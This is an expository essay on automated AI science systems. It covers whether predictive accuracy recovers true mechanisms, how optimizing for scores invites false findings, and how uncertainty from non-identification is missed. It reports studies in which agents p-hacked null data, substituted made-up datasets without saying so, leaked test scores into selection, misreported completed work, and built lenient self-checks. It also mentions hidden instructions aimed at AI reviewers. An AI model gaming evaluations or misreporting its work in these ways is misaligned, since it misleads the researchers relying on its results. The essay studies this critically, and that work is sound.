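In one drag trial, the agent's analysis gave an exponent of about 1.54, close to the true 1.6. The agent reported linear drag anyway because it was simpler. Its forecast errors, relative to a fixed scale, were 2.3% on the continuation and 8.4% from the new starting point. Both were under the 10% limit, so a benchmark that scored only prediction would have passed the answer. The model's familiarity with textbook physics may explain the choice, but the data may also not have been good enough to rule out linear drag. Chauhan planned to check whether the data could rule it out by fitting both kinds of law and penalizing the extra parameter, but had not finished.

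Chauhan had graded only 22 of the 60 planned trials, and only two of those used familiar laws, so there is no useful comparison between familiar and altered laws and no measure of how much familiarity hurts. The two worlds under review may also have design faults, and one turned out to have a simple conserved quantity that the design did not intend. Without those worlds, 7 of 17 trials succeeded at prediction and 5 of 17 at finding the law. The results show that a trial can predict accurately without finding the law, or find the law without predicting accurately, but the percentages could change a good deal.

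### Peas without a breeding record

McCormick used Mendel's peas to show that a record of the experimental design can matter more than how well a theory fits the data. Mendel crossed round yellow peas with wrinkled green ones, then crossed the offspring with one another. In the second generation, the four combinations of shape and colour appear in the ratio 9:3:3:1. Mendel's theory explains this ratio by hereditary factors that each parent passes on. But tossing two weighted coins for each pea would give the same ratio, if one coin made the pea round and the other made it yellow, each with probability 3/4.

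These explanations disagree about other crosses. If a round yellow plant from Mendel's first generation is crossed with a wrinkled green one, Mendel's theory predicts equal numbers of all four kinds, but the coins would still give 9:3:3:1. The parents' appearance is not enough to predict the result either, because a pure-bred round yellow plant would have only round yellow offspring in the same cross.

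McCormick trained 60 small neural networks, which differed only in their random starting point, on 6,000 simulated second-generation offspring. He then trained another 60 on data from four kinds of cross, each labelled. All the networks had to predict the offspring of a round yellow and a wrinkled green plant. He measured disagreement by adding up the differences between each network's four probabilities and the group's average, then averaging the totals over the networks. With the labelled data, disagreement fell from 0.095 to 0.029 among networks that predicted nearly as well as the best, and from 0.189 to 0.095 among all the networks.

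The labelled data included the cross that the networks had to predict, so the labels alone don't explain why those networks agreed. The unlabelled data came only from round yellow parents, so the networks trained on it had to extrapolate to a new kind of cross. Even if all 60 networks agree, they can still be wrong. The simulation illustrates well how equally accurate predictors can differ on an untested case, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens in research.

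### Genes in real cells

Biologists have been running a larger test on models of living cells. A single-cell foundation model is a neural network trained on gene activity in millions of individual cells, often by hiding the activity of some genes and having the network predict it from the rest. Researchers hoped the models would learn from this how genes regulate one another, and could then predict the effects of switching a gene on or off.

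*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five foundation models and two other deep-learning models with deliberately crude rules. One data set recorded what happened when researchers activated each of 100 genes alone and 124 pairs of genes together. For pairs, the crude rule added the two separate effects on a logarithmic scale, and every deep-learning model had a substantially larger error than this rule. For single genes that were not altered in the training data, no model consistently beat a rule that always predicted the average response in that data. For most genes, three of the foundation models made the same prediction regardless of which gene was altered.

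Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) reached a similar conclusion at the drug company Pfizer in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*. So did *Systema*, in which averages over altered cells did about as well as three established methods across ten data sets. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports a similar pattern for predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a known stimulus.

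The ranking of methods can depend heavily on the score, though. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on six data sets. With one common measure, raising the number of genes counted from 50 to the maximum changed the best method in 86.7% of comparisons. The paper traced much of the problem to software that copies a single prediction many times, to match the number of real cells, and then treats the copies as independent evidence. With 100 copies and 100 untreated cells, this inflates the test statistic by a factor of about 7.6. In a comparison designed to limit the problem, the best method overall was a random forest that used a database of known gene functions.

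*What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) presents a specialized model, with built-in assumptions about how alterations act, that beat both general foundation models and simple baselines such as a random forest. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that the comparison is still unsettled because foundation models do better on some newer measures.

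Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, take the orbit and single-cell results together as evidence that training for prediction does not reliably produce mechanisms. That is reasonable, but the orbit model predicted extremely well without the mechanism, while the cell models predicted the effects of interventions poorly. A defender of prediction can fairly reply that the cell models never passed the relevant test. Their results do show that skill at describing ordinary cells transfers badly to deliberately altered cells. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) likewise found that the models best at organizing cells by their normal state were not necessarily the best at predicting the effects of alterations.

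The kind of training data seems to matter a lot. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues got their best results on new genes from a simple linear model first trained on gene alterations in a separate data set. Training on huge collections of ordinary cells added little.

### Looking for the wiring inside the model

Nobody has a full list of which genes regulate which in real cells, so it is hard to check whether a model has learned it. In *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by simulating 128 genes with known regulatory links. They trained a model on eight million ordinary simulated cells, then on cells in which they had altered each gene in turn. The model captured the main direction of the responses, but its error across all genes (0.855) was larger than the error from always predicting the average response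 (0.606).

The researchers then traced each prediction back to the inputs that contributed to it, but the result matched the true wiring only weakly. Simply comparing altered with unaltered cells in the data revealed the wiring much better, so the data contained the information but the model had not captured it.

They also simulated a laboratory that knows only a few of the connections. The tracing looked successful against randomly chosen targets, but no better than chance against networks they had rewired at random while keeping each gene's number of connections. The method picked out genes that respond strongly but could not identify which of them the altered gene regulated directly. A laboratory that used only the easier comparison, with random targets, would have believed it had found regulators.

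*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) found a related problem in two widely used models of real cells. The models' attention weights, which control how much each gene's representation draws on the others, contained some biological structure, but they did not improve predictions about altered genes beyond what simple facts about individual genes provided.

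Models that predict equally well can still rely on different parts of the input. In *ISAAC*, Tarantino, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict whether a drug will bind to a protein. They altered parts of the input that biologists expect to matter for binding, then altered an equal number of other parts, and compared how far the prediction moved. Models with similar accuracy responded quite differently. The method relies on biologists being right about which parts matter, so a model that doesn't respond more strongly to those parts might have found something biologists had missed.

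### When prediction does find the mechanism

A predictive score favours the right mechanism when the wrong ones make worse predictions on the cases tested. The altered pendulum in Synthetic Universes shows how easily a test can omit cases that expose a wrong mechanism. One agent reported that the restoring force is proportional to the angle, and its forecasts were off by less than 1%. The true law has a sine, which weakens the force at large angles, and an extra term, which strengthens it. Between about 30° and 75° these effects nearly cancel, so the force is within a few percent of being proportional to the angle. At 150°, the agent's law would overstate the force about threefold. A single release from that angle would distinguish the two laws better than any number of forecasts for moderate swings.

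The orbit experiments have the same limitation. Their main simulations left out the pull of planets on one another, so every path was an exact ellipse and a geometric rule could predict it as well as Newton's law. Learning about forces would have improved the model's predictions little. Simulating planets large enough to disturb one another's orbits would be a harder test, because simple ellipses would then predict the wrong positions.

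Even with the right cases in the data, a learner may reduce its error without learning the mechanism. GPT-5-mini did this when it used well-chosen interventions to fit one equation. The model trained on simulated cells captured far less information about their wiring than the cells contained. Constraints can help by making the mechanism the easiest way to predict well, as the short memory did for orbits. Vafa and colleagues note that another group had already recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbital data by building his laws of motion into a network. But the more researchers have to build in, the less of the discovery they can credit to prediction.

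To settle the dispute, researchers would need a set of worlds whose laws they know, and they would first have to confirm that the data can distinguish each law from its rivals. They would train systems of increasing size only to predict, without using knowledge of the law to choose constraints. They would test each system on a kind of intervention missing from its training, and measure how accurate its forecasts are and whether it has recovered the law. Defenders of prediction would be right about questions the data can settle if recovery became nearly certain as forecasts improved, but wrong if large systems kept forecasting new interventions accurately with the wrong law.

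Chauhan has planned 40 further trials that would do a small part of this for agents. They would show the agent increasingly long stretches of an orbit, or increasingly wide ranges of a spring's movement, without changing the law. If agents recovered the law more often as the evidence grew, many of the earlier failures probably came from weak data. If agents kept reporting the familiar law after the data clearly favoured the altered one, the problem would be how they use evidence, and more data might not help.

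## What happens when a system optimizes its score hard?

An automated science system keeps the best-scoring of many candidates, so its results depend on what kind of candidate scores highest. In the 1970s the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The usual modern version, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

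The law is too strong if taken literally. Suppose a candidate's score is its true quality plus luck, which are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best score among 100 candidates will be about 3.5 on average, and half of that will be quality. Among 100,000 candidates it will be about 6.2, and half will again be quality. The score overstates the winner's quality, but searching more candidates still finds better ones.

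Now suppose that one candidate in 10,000 contains a bug that gives it a score of 10 whatever its quality. A search through 100 candidates has a 1% chance of including one, while a search through 100,000 will almost certainly include several, and one of them will get the top score. Its expected quality is zero, so the larger search selects a worse candidate, on average, than the smaller one.

A system can reach a false finding by trying so many things that one passes by luck, by letting information about the test data leak into its fitting, or by exploiting the evaluator to score well for the wrong reason. Testing on new data will expose a lucky result, and usually a leaked one, but a trick that worked on the evaluator will probably work again.

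### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a system runs 1,000 independent tests of hypotheses, all of them false. Each test gives a z-score, the apparent effect divided by its standard error. The best of the 1,000 will average about 3.2, which would look impressive on its own, with a p-value of about 0.0006. The chance that at least one hypothesis passes p < 0.001 is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The system can divide its threshold by the number of tries, which statisticians call a Bonferroni correction, or it can test whatever passed again on new data:

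| Rule for reporting a finding | Chance of at least one false finding | Chance of reporting a real effect with an average z-score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| p < 0.001 | 63% | 46% |
| p < 0.00005, which is 0.05 divided by 1,000 | 5% | 19% |
| p < 0.001, then p < 0.05 on an equal amount of new data | 5% | 42% |

Testing on new data works better here because only about one false hypothesis reaches the second round, so that round needs little correction. Correcting for the number of tests requires no new data, but it misses more real effects and works only if every test is counted. A system that ran 1,000 tests but corrected for only 20 would still have a 92% chance of at least one false finding.

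*The Certainty Bound* (2026) works out the extreme case, in which a researcher keeps trying analyses until one is significant and never publishes the null results. As the number of tries grows, the share of significant findings that are true falls to the share of hypotheses that were true to begin with, and a significant result stops being evidence that a hypothesis is true.

### Agents that choose their own analyses

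In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero, and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, and GPT-6.1-Sol's was 88%.

That request was close to an instruction to search. The damage was much smaller in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026). Eleven language models estimated the effect of a treatment that did nothing, and each could try ten ways of adjusting the estimate. They reported a false effect in 9.6% to 12.5% of experiments. With ten independent tests, the rate would have been 40%, but ten adjustments of one comparison tend to agree. When the models had to fix each adjustment before seeing the batch of data that would test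 it, the rate fell to between 5.4% and 7.9%. When the researchers reanalysed those same adjustments on the complete data and picked the most significant, the rate rose back to between 8.8% and 12.1%, so the protection came from choosing each adjustment before seeing the data that would test it.

Preregistration is hard to enforce when researchers use a language model to produce their data, for example by labeling texts. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that anyone can query a released model at any time, so a researcher can run an analysis first and register it afterwards. Registering the analysis for a model that doesn't exist yet would prevent this.

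Testing on fresh data reduces false positives, but it can also miss real effects. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents looked for ways to forecast financial returns and reported success in 16% to 44% of samples that contained no real predictor, compared with 8% for a regression test corrected for multiple tries. A test on a held-out period cut false positives to 5% or less, but it detected a weak real predictor in only 25% to 28% of the samples that commercial agents had analysed.

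Agents sometimes correct for multiple tries themselves. Gunsilius and colleagues found that this doesn't work, because the agent has already looked at the data when it decides which analyses to count. Their alternative relies on the fact that an agent, unlike a human analyst, is a program that one can run again. They draw many smaller random samples from the data, run the agent's chosen analysis on each, and sort the samples by whether the result looks at least as favourable as the original. Then they restart the agent on samples of both kinds and count how often it chooses the same analysis:

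corrected p = p × (chance of choosing this analysis when it looks this favourable) / (overall chance of choosing it)

If an agent is twice as likely to choose an analysis when the result looks good, a p-value of 0.04 is corrected to 0.08. In simulations, this correction brought the false positive rate close to 5%. On data from a well-known minimum wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept choosing the same analysis. On immigration data, GPT-6-Luna openly tried to restrain its search but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

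The method needs the agent to repeat its choice reasonably often, which it may not do if the request is as open as "find me something interesting". It also assumes the agent accurately reports what it did, which a good deal of evidence contradicts.

### Test scores that were too good

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task that could not have appeared in any training data, where a hidden rule sorts strings of coloured shapes into two classes. They secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A model that learned the rule perfectly would agree with only about 80% or 70% of the labels, so a much higher score would be a sign of cheating or error.

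The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97.5% and 100% in four of 20 runs. It had used only part of the dataset or made up a new one, and its papers did not always say so. It had not peeked at the test data, which is what Luo and colleagues had designed the trap to catch. Agent Laboratory also used partial or made-up datasets in two runs, and in one of them it logged faster prototyping as the reason. The substitutions may therefore have begun as a convenience. But a system that keeps high-scoring runs will tend to keep those in which a substitution made the task easier.

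Another trap did reveal leakage. Each system chooses among several candidate projects before it writes a paper, and the component that chooses has access to the test scores. Luo and colleagues took sets of five candidates and reversed their test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that candidate before the switch but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. A real candidate's test score would rarely conflict so starkly with its other results. But once a system has used test scores to choose, the winner's test score is no longer a fair estimate of how it will do on new data, even if no model ever trained on a test example.

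Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system picked whichever metric made its results look best. Both systems ran on models that are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

### Papers that do not match their records

More recent agents still have trouble with accurate reporting. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists, nearly all connected with US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to 15 papers and to set the conditions that a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents attempted all 15. None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition, and 114 failed a check of their integrity:

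| Defect | Papers, out of 135 |
|---|---|
| The paper and its code did not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claimed work that the agent had not done | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |

The standard was strict because a paper failed if it missed a single item. But requiring only 90% of the items would not have changed the result for any paper by six of the nine agents. Under the looser standard, GPT-6-Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6-Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. GPT-6-Astra was also the judge, so some of its lead could come from leniency towards its own work.

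Nobody trained or selected these agents on the integrity check, so the study doesn't show that optimization caused the defects. It does show that agents can be lenient when they judge their own work. The researchers relaunched each agent up to five times, stopping when it judged its paper complete. They read the records of 64 attempts by hand and found lenient self-checking in 58. In one, Claude Fable 5 accidentally left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then built a checker from that schedule, so the checker missed the omission and reported 41 of 41 runs complete.

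In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 firsthand accounts of systems that found unexpected ways to do well, many by exploiting the evaluator. One algorithm learned to seek out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game, which made it appear to succeed. Dharna and colleagues also note that language models can manipulate the labelling systems used to measure their performance. The same kind of search produced designs for quantum optics experiments that had seemed impossible, and they argue that exploits and discoveries come from one process. They chose the cases for being surprising, so the collection cannot show how common exploits are.

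### A society of 936 agents

A much larger experiment gives some reason for optimism. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), agents run by 35 human laboratories spent twelve weeks writing 936 studies, sharing them on a preprint server and reviewing one another. Nobody required the agents to correct themselves, but 20 of the 62 in the first laboratory did so openly before their studies came out. Only 22.6% of the 936 studies reported support for their main hypothesis.

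These agents behaved very differently from the ones that found significant effects in empty data, perhaps partly because people asked them for different things. Gunsilius and colleagues asked for a compelling finding, whereas this community came to give negative results the same credit as positive ones, and agents then cited both equally often.

The agents were also good at catching exploits when they looked at code. They had founded a journal, and during a pause in reviewing, its editor, an agent, read the code behind three submissions and found a flaw in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, one prompt contained the functions the model was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Less than two minutes after the editor's warning, another agent withdrew one of its own papers because it had discovered that benchmark answers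 had leaked into the experiment. The paper had reported 91.7% accuracy. Without the leak, accuracy was 64.6%, and the result was no longer significant.

Referees that read only the text did much worse. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions openly described the limitation. A guest editor then turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data. The study's headline conclusion was overturned by 77 of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major and 24 of the 120 they had called minor. The agents could check whether a number matched its output, but were worse at working out what it meant. Of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% presented the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was none.

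### Reviewer approval as an objective

Many systems aim, directly or indirectly, at approval. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* reports that human reviewers accepted three of four papers by an AI system called Carl without knowing who had written them. People had helped with the papers to varying degrees. Google's ScientistTwo aims at approval from AI reviewers instead. Torres (2026) notes in *No. 027* of the newsletter *The Hallway Track* that these reviewers score its papers higher than human papers accepted at leading conferences.

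Approval is easy to game because a reviewer usually sees only the paper. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for four kinds of flaw in AI-written research. It was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, which is close to chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code as well. Even with the logs and code, it wrongly flagged 30% of sound projects. In the 936-agent experiment, none of the 21 text-only judges passed a basic test with scrambled words. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, describes people hiding instructions to AI reviewers in published figures, instructions that have nothing to do with the quality of the research.

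AI review also affects how people interpret that experiment. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research. According to Maier, two Gemini models made that judgment from the text alone, and the advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from human ones.

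Training a reviewer on expert opinion would help with some of this. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a survey in which 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Existing AI judges agreed only weakly with the scientists. A small model trained on the ratings did up to 27% better than the leading models and came close to the consistency of human reviewers. But the scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own, and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new. A system that optimized its score from the trained model would therefore learn to propose familiar ideas.

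### Combining imperfect objectives

If every score has flaws, one might hope that the flaws would cancel out. *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* tests this on a search for programs that solve 3-SAT, a standard kind of logic puzzle in which a program must find true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. A language model wrote 42 objectives, and each one ranked every program. The system combined the rankings, giving each objective the weight

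weight = max(median agreement with the other objectives, 0) × 0.9^age

where age is how many rounds ago the model wrote it. An objective that disagreed with most of the others therefore counted for nothing. On new puzzles with 2,560 variables, the leading program needed less than a 38th as many steps as a carefully tuned earlier solver.

The comparison with single objectives is less clear. Two searches with the combined objective learned to solve puzzles with up to 1,280 and 1,810 variables, while two searches with one objective written by an expert reached 2,560 and 640. Combining objectives may make results steadier, but a good objective alone can do better, and two runs of each are too few to say much about steadiness.

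Voting also cannot remove an error that the objectives share. Suppose each objective's error has a shared part and an independent part, each with variance 1. A single objective then has an error variance of 2, and the average of 42 has 1 + 1/42, or about 1.02. Adding more objectives would never bring it below 1. The paper calls this danger an echo chamber, and in its system another agent adjusts the weights to guard against it. That agent is also a language model, so it may make the same errors. Similarly, when the 936 agents could see one another's scores, they clustered around an early leader.

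A vote also leaves out anything that no objective measures. Bisht and colleagues call this the McNamara fallacy, in which people measure what is easy to measure and end up treating everything else as if it didn't exist. They cite a study of 41.3 million papers, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and that AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% narrower range of topics. Productive scientists may simply adopt AI sooner, but the narrowing would be expected if researchers moved towards questions that are easy to score.

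### Which objective is hardest to game?

The five views' objectives have different weaknesses, though no study has compared them under equal optimization pressure. A system can inflate its count of identified causal claims by assuming there are no confounders. A system rewarded for surprise has more to gain if it starts out badly informed. A fixed formula for simplicity, such as a symbol count, is hard to fool, but a short equation can easily be false. If a reader judges the explanation instead, the system is optimizing for the reader's approval. A reward for severe tests requires a complete record of what the system tried and a good estimate of how a false claim would have done on the same tests.

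Predicting data that do not exist yet is probably the hardest objective to game, because nobody can leak a measurement before making it and good writing won't change the result. The system could still choose easy things to predict. When The AI Scientist v2 could see earlier results on each benchmark, it chose from the easiest of five levels 47% of the time, compared with 18% when it could not. Someone else should therefore choose the cases and count the forecasts. If those cases are interventions, the prediction comes close to a severe test. Even a prediction that nobody can game may come from the wrong mechanism, as the models of planetary orbits showed.

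Researchers could check this ranking by building simulated worlds with known laws, including some with no effects to find, and running the same model with each of the five objectives. They would leave a file of test answers where the system could read it, let the system choose from thousands of possible analyses, and use a reviewer known to favor confident prose for any objective that needs a judge. They would then let the system keep the best of 10 candidates, then of 1,000, then of 100,000, and each time compare its score with its true error, which only the researchers could see. As the score improves, the error should keep falling if the objective is hard to game, but will start to rise at some point if it is easy to game. The researchers could rank the objectives by the number of candidates at which the error starts to rise. They should repeat the experiment with training in place of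 search, because a system that learns from its rewards can get better at finding exploits, while one that only searches has to find them by chance.

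## Can a system tell how far its evidence reaches?

An automated science system can run a single analysis, with no leaked answers and no discarded attempts, and still report a false cause with a tiny margin of error. This happens because the usual margins of error cover only part of the uncertainty in the result.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a barometer's logbook records 20 days with a low needle, 15 of which had storms. Even someone who knew that the chance of a storm was exactly 75% could not tell whether a storm would follow the next low reading. Researchers call this randomness in outcomes aleatoric uncertainty. The 75% is also only an estimate. Its standard error, the typical size of the error from a limited sample, is about 10 percentage points with 20 low-needle days and 1 point with 2,000. But even 2,000 such days would not show whether the needle causes storms. McCormick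 calls this structural identification uncertainty.

| Source of uncertainty | Open question about the barometer | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness in outcomes | Will the next low reading bring a storm? | Nothing, as long as the needle is the only measurement |
| Limited data | How often do storms follow a low reading? | More entries in the logbook |
| Non-identification | Does the needle cause storms? | An experiment, a new kind of measurement or an added assumption |

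Machine learning researchers usually divide uncertainty into only two kinds, aleatoric and epistemic (due to a lack of knowledge). McCormick counts non-identification as epistemic but argues that the usual tools measure epistemic uncertainty relative to a chosen model. If that model has no hidden common cause, the tools don't account for the possibility of one. A single figure for epistemic uncertainty can also lead readers to think that more data would reduce it.

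### How a false effect becomes more precise

Return to the gene whose activity has a correlation of 0.6 with the severity of a disease, and suppose that a hidden factor produces all of it. Changing the gene's activity would do nothing, so the true effect is 0. A system that fits a straight line to the records will find a slope of about 0.6, with a standard error of

√( (1 − 0.6²) / n ) = 0.8 / √n

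where n is the number of patients. If the fitted slope is exactly 0.6, the system gets these results:

| Patients | Standard error | 95% interval | Distance from the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.44 to 0.76 | 7.5 standard errors |
| 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.584 to 0.616 | 75 standard errors |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0008 | 0.598 to 0.602 | 750 standard errors |

The arithmetic is correct, and someone who wants to forecast severity from gene activity can rely on it. As an estimate of the causal effect, though, the slope has two sources of error:

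estimate − true effect = (estimate − 0.6) + (0.6 − 0)

The first bracket is sampling error, which shrinks as patients are added, and the second is confounding, which stays at 0.6. The standard error measures only the first bracket, so with 10,000 patients it understates the real error by a factor of 75. A system that writes "raising the gene's activity increases severity by 0.600, give or take 0.016" has calculated correctly, but it is wrong to write "raising", because that claims a causal effect.

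### What a prior can do

A Bayesian system can include confounding in the calculation. Let b be the effect of the gene on the disease and c the hidden factor's contribution to the slope, so that the slope is s = b + c. The records depend only on s. Bayes' rule then gives

p(b, s | data) = p(b | s) · p(s | data)

More data sharpen p(s | data), but p(b | s) comes entirely from the prior, the system's beliefs before it saw any records. Suppose the prior treats b and c as independent and normally distributed around 0. With unlimited data and a slope of 0.6, the conclusion depends on how large the system expected each of them to be:

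| Prior belief | Standard deviation of b | Standard deviation of c | 95% range for the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either could be large | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.39 to 0.99 |
| Confounding is slight | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.50 to 0.69 |
| The effect is slight | 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.09 to 0.10 |

If either b or c could be large, the records reduce the standard deviation of b from 0.5 to 0.354, because they show that b and c add up to 0.6. But the first 100 patients already reduce it to 0.356, and the next million barely change it.

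A system that follows the rules of probability therefore avoids false certainty if it allows for substantial confounding. If it treats substantial confounding as unlikely, it follows the same rules but ends up nearly as confident in a false effect as the ordinary regression, which in effect assumes that c is exactly zero.

### Scientist AI

The most ambitious plan for a system that keeps its uncertainty is Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Despite the name, it is meant to answer questions with probabilities and have no goals of its own, so it differs from the agents usually called AI scientists. One part, the world model, generates causal theories. Another part, the inference machine, averages their predictions, giving each theory a weight proportional to

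2^(−length of the theory in bits) × P(data | theory)

Ordinary training allows a model to assign all the probability to one explanation when several fit equally well, whereas Scientist AI would keep them all. If it gave equal weight to the three causal explanations of the gene's correlation, it would report a one in three chance that a drug against the gene could work. This estimate would be much more useful to a drug company than a confident yes or no, because it might justify a small trial but not a large investment.

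The data cannot change those odds, because all three readings give the data the same probability. The weights depend on the lengths of the theories. If describing a hidden factor takes ten extra bits, each of the other two readings starts with 1,024 times as much weight. The hidden factor is the true explanation here, but the system would give it a probability of 1 in 2,049, and data from a billion patients would not raise it. In a language with a short word for "hidden common cause", the odds could be even. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* leaves open how to choose the language.

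Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the design in more detail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They call a predictor honest if its answers depend on its prior, models and data, and never on the effects those answers would have. They accept that an honest predictor can be wrong if it has a bad prior or too little data. More computing power brings its answers closer to the correct Bayesian probabilities for its data, but does not make those probabilities more accurate.

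They also assume that at least one of the available causal models is correct, and that the data will eventually narrow down the causal model as far as all possible observations could. Even then, several models may fit. Bengio and colleagues note that their framework will contain causal models that nobody can tell apart, such as one in which an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds and another in which the reverse is true.

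The most useful addition for science is probably what Bengio and colleagues call contextualization. Before training, developers would mark every record as either a fact, such as a direct measurement, or a claim somebody made. The system would then separately estimate whether each claim is true. A thousand papers that repeat one confounded finding would count as a thousand claims, which the system could explain by a shared mistake. Training a language model to continue those papers does less to encourage that explanation. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but don't give a finished method for it.

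The new design can also decline to answer, but its formal rule for doing so depends on whether answering would raise the predicted risk of harm, so a harmless question that the data cannot settle would not trigger the rule. The case for the design still rests mainly on theory, though in July 2026 LawZero, the Montreal organization developing Scientist AI, announced a donation of computing power from NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components at scale (LawZero, 2026).

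A probability alone doesn't show what kind of uncertainty it reflects. A 50% chance could describe a coin toss or two rival theories that no existing data can separate. A system that keeps several theories could distinguish these cases by calculating how much its uncertainty is expected to fall with more records and with an experiment. If the expected reduction is zero for the records and substantial for the experiment, its present data do not identify the answer. A system that has kept only one theory cannot make this comparison.

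### Narrative collapse

A system that has kept several theories may still describe only one of them in its report. McCormick calls this narrative collapse, in which several incompatible mechanisms fit the evidence but the system presents an account that reads as settled. A ranked list of factors can have the same fault unless it shows which explanations are incompatible, what each one assumes, which conclusions hold under all of them, and what evidence would distinguish them.

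Scientists also settle on one story too early, as many did with miasma. McCormick worries that language models can quickly produce many such stories. In a long conversation, a model that has argued for one mechanism may keep elaborating on it when a user asks follow-up questions. McCormick leaves open the empirical question of how often this happens.

A better writer or a cleverer analyst cannot solve the problem, for the same reason that more data of the same kind cannot. McCormick states the limit as Proposition 3. Let q(M) be the answer to a question if mechanism M is true, and let â be any rule that turns data into one answer. If two compatible mechanisms give different answers, then

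min over rules â of [ max over compatible mechanisms M of P(â ≠ q(M)) ] ≥ 1/2

With k different answers, the bound rises to 1 − 1/k. If the gene's effect could be 0.6, 0 or −1, any rule that has to pick one will be wrong at least two thirds of the time under at least one mechanism.

This bound concerns the worst case. In practice, a system with good background knowledge might pick the right mechanism nearly every time. The proposition also covers only rules that must give a single answer. A system that listed all three possible effects and proposed a randomized experiment to decide between them would not be wrong, whichever one was true.

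### Do ensembles and calibration solve it?

Existing measures of epistemic uncertainty can miss this problem, although it is often described as ordinary epistemic uncertainty. One such measure is the disagreement among an ensemble, a group of separately trained models. In the gene example, regressions on random resamples of 10,000 patients would typically differ from one another by only about 0.01, so the ensemble would show little uncertainty about a false effect.

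McCormick's simulation of Mendel's peas shows the same problem with neural networks. The best networks trained without labelled crosses disagreed by only 0.095. But their average put the probability of round yellow offspring at nearly one half, whereas Mendel's theory puts it at one quarter. The ensemble's error, measured in the same way, was more than four times its disagreement.

Ensembles are better at showing how far the evidence reaches when their models can make different predictions. In another simulation, McCormick trained 22 models of three types on 20 measurements, two of which were nearly identical. All the models had similarly small errors on new data, but their predictions diverged widely when one of those two measurements changed and everything else stayed fixed. A system could use this check to detect that it shouldn't trust any single model. But someone has to think of running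 the check, and the ensemble has to include models that respond differently to the change.

Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often things happen. If a system assigns a 70% probability to each of many claims, about 70% of them should be true. A forecaster that relies on the barometer can be calibrated without being able to predict what would happen if someone moved the needle by hand.

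Developers could calibrate causal claims directly by collecting old findings that later experiments tested. Suppose 30% of a system's causal claims from patient records held up in randomized trials. The system could then attach a 30% probability to its next such claim. This would be better than reporting a standard error of 0.008, but it would not show which claims would hold up. The 30% could also be too high if researchers mostly run trials on the more promising claims.

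A system with a causal diagram can also check identification directly. McCormick cites a procedure by Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl that can check, for many diagrams with hidden variables, whether observational data are enough to determine the effect of an intervention. In the gene example, the effect is identified, at 0.6, if the diagram has only an arrow from X to Y, but not if it also has a hidden cause of both. A system can therefore work out how far its evidence reaches under given assumptions, but it can't use this procedure to choose the diagram.

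### The Kosmos audit

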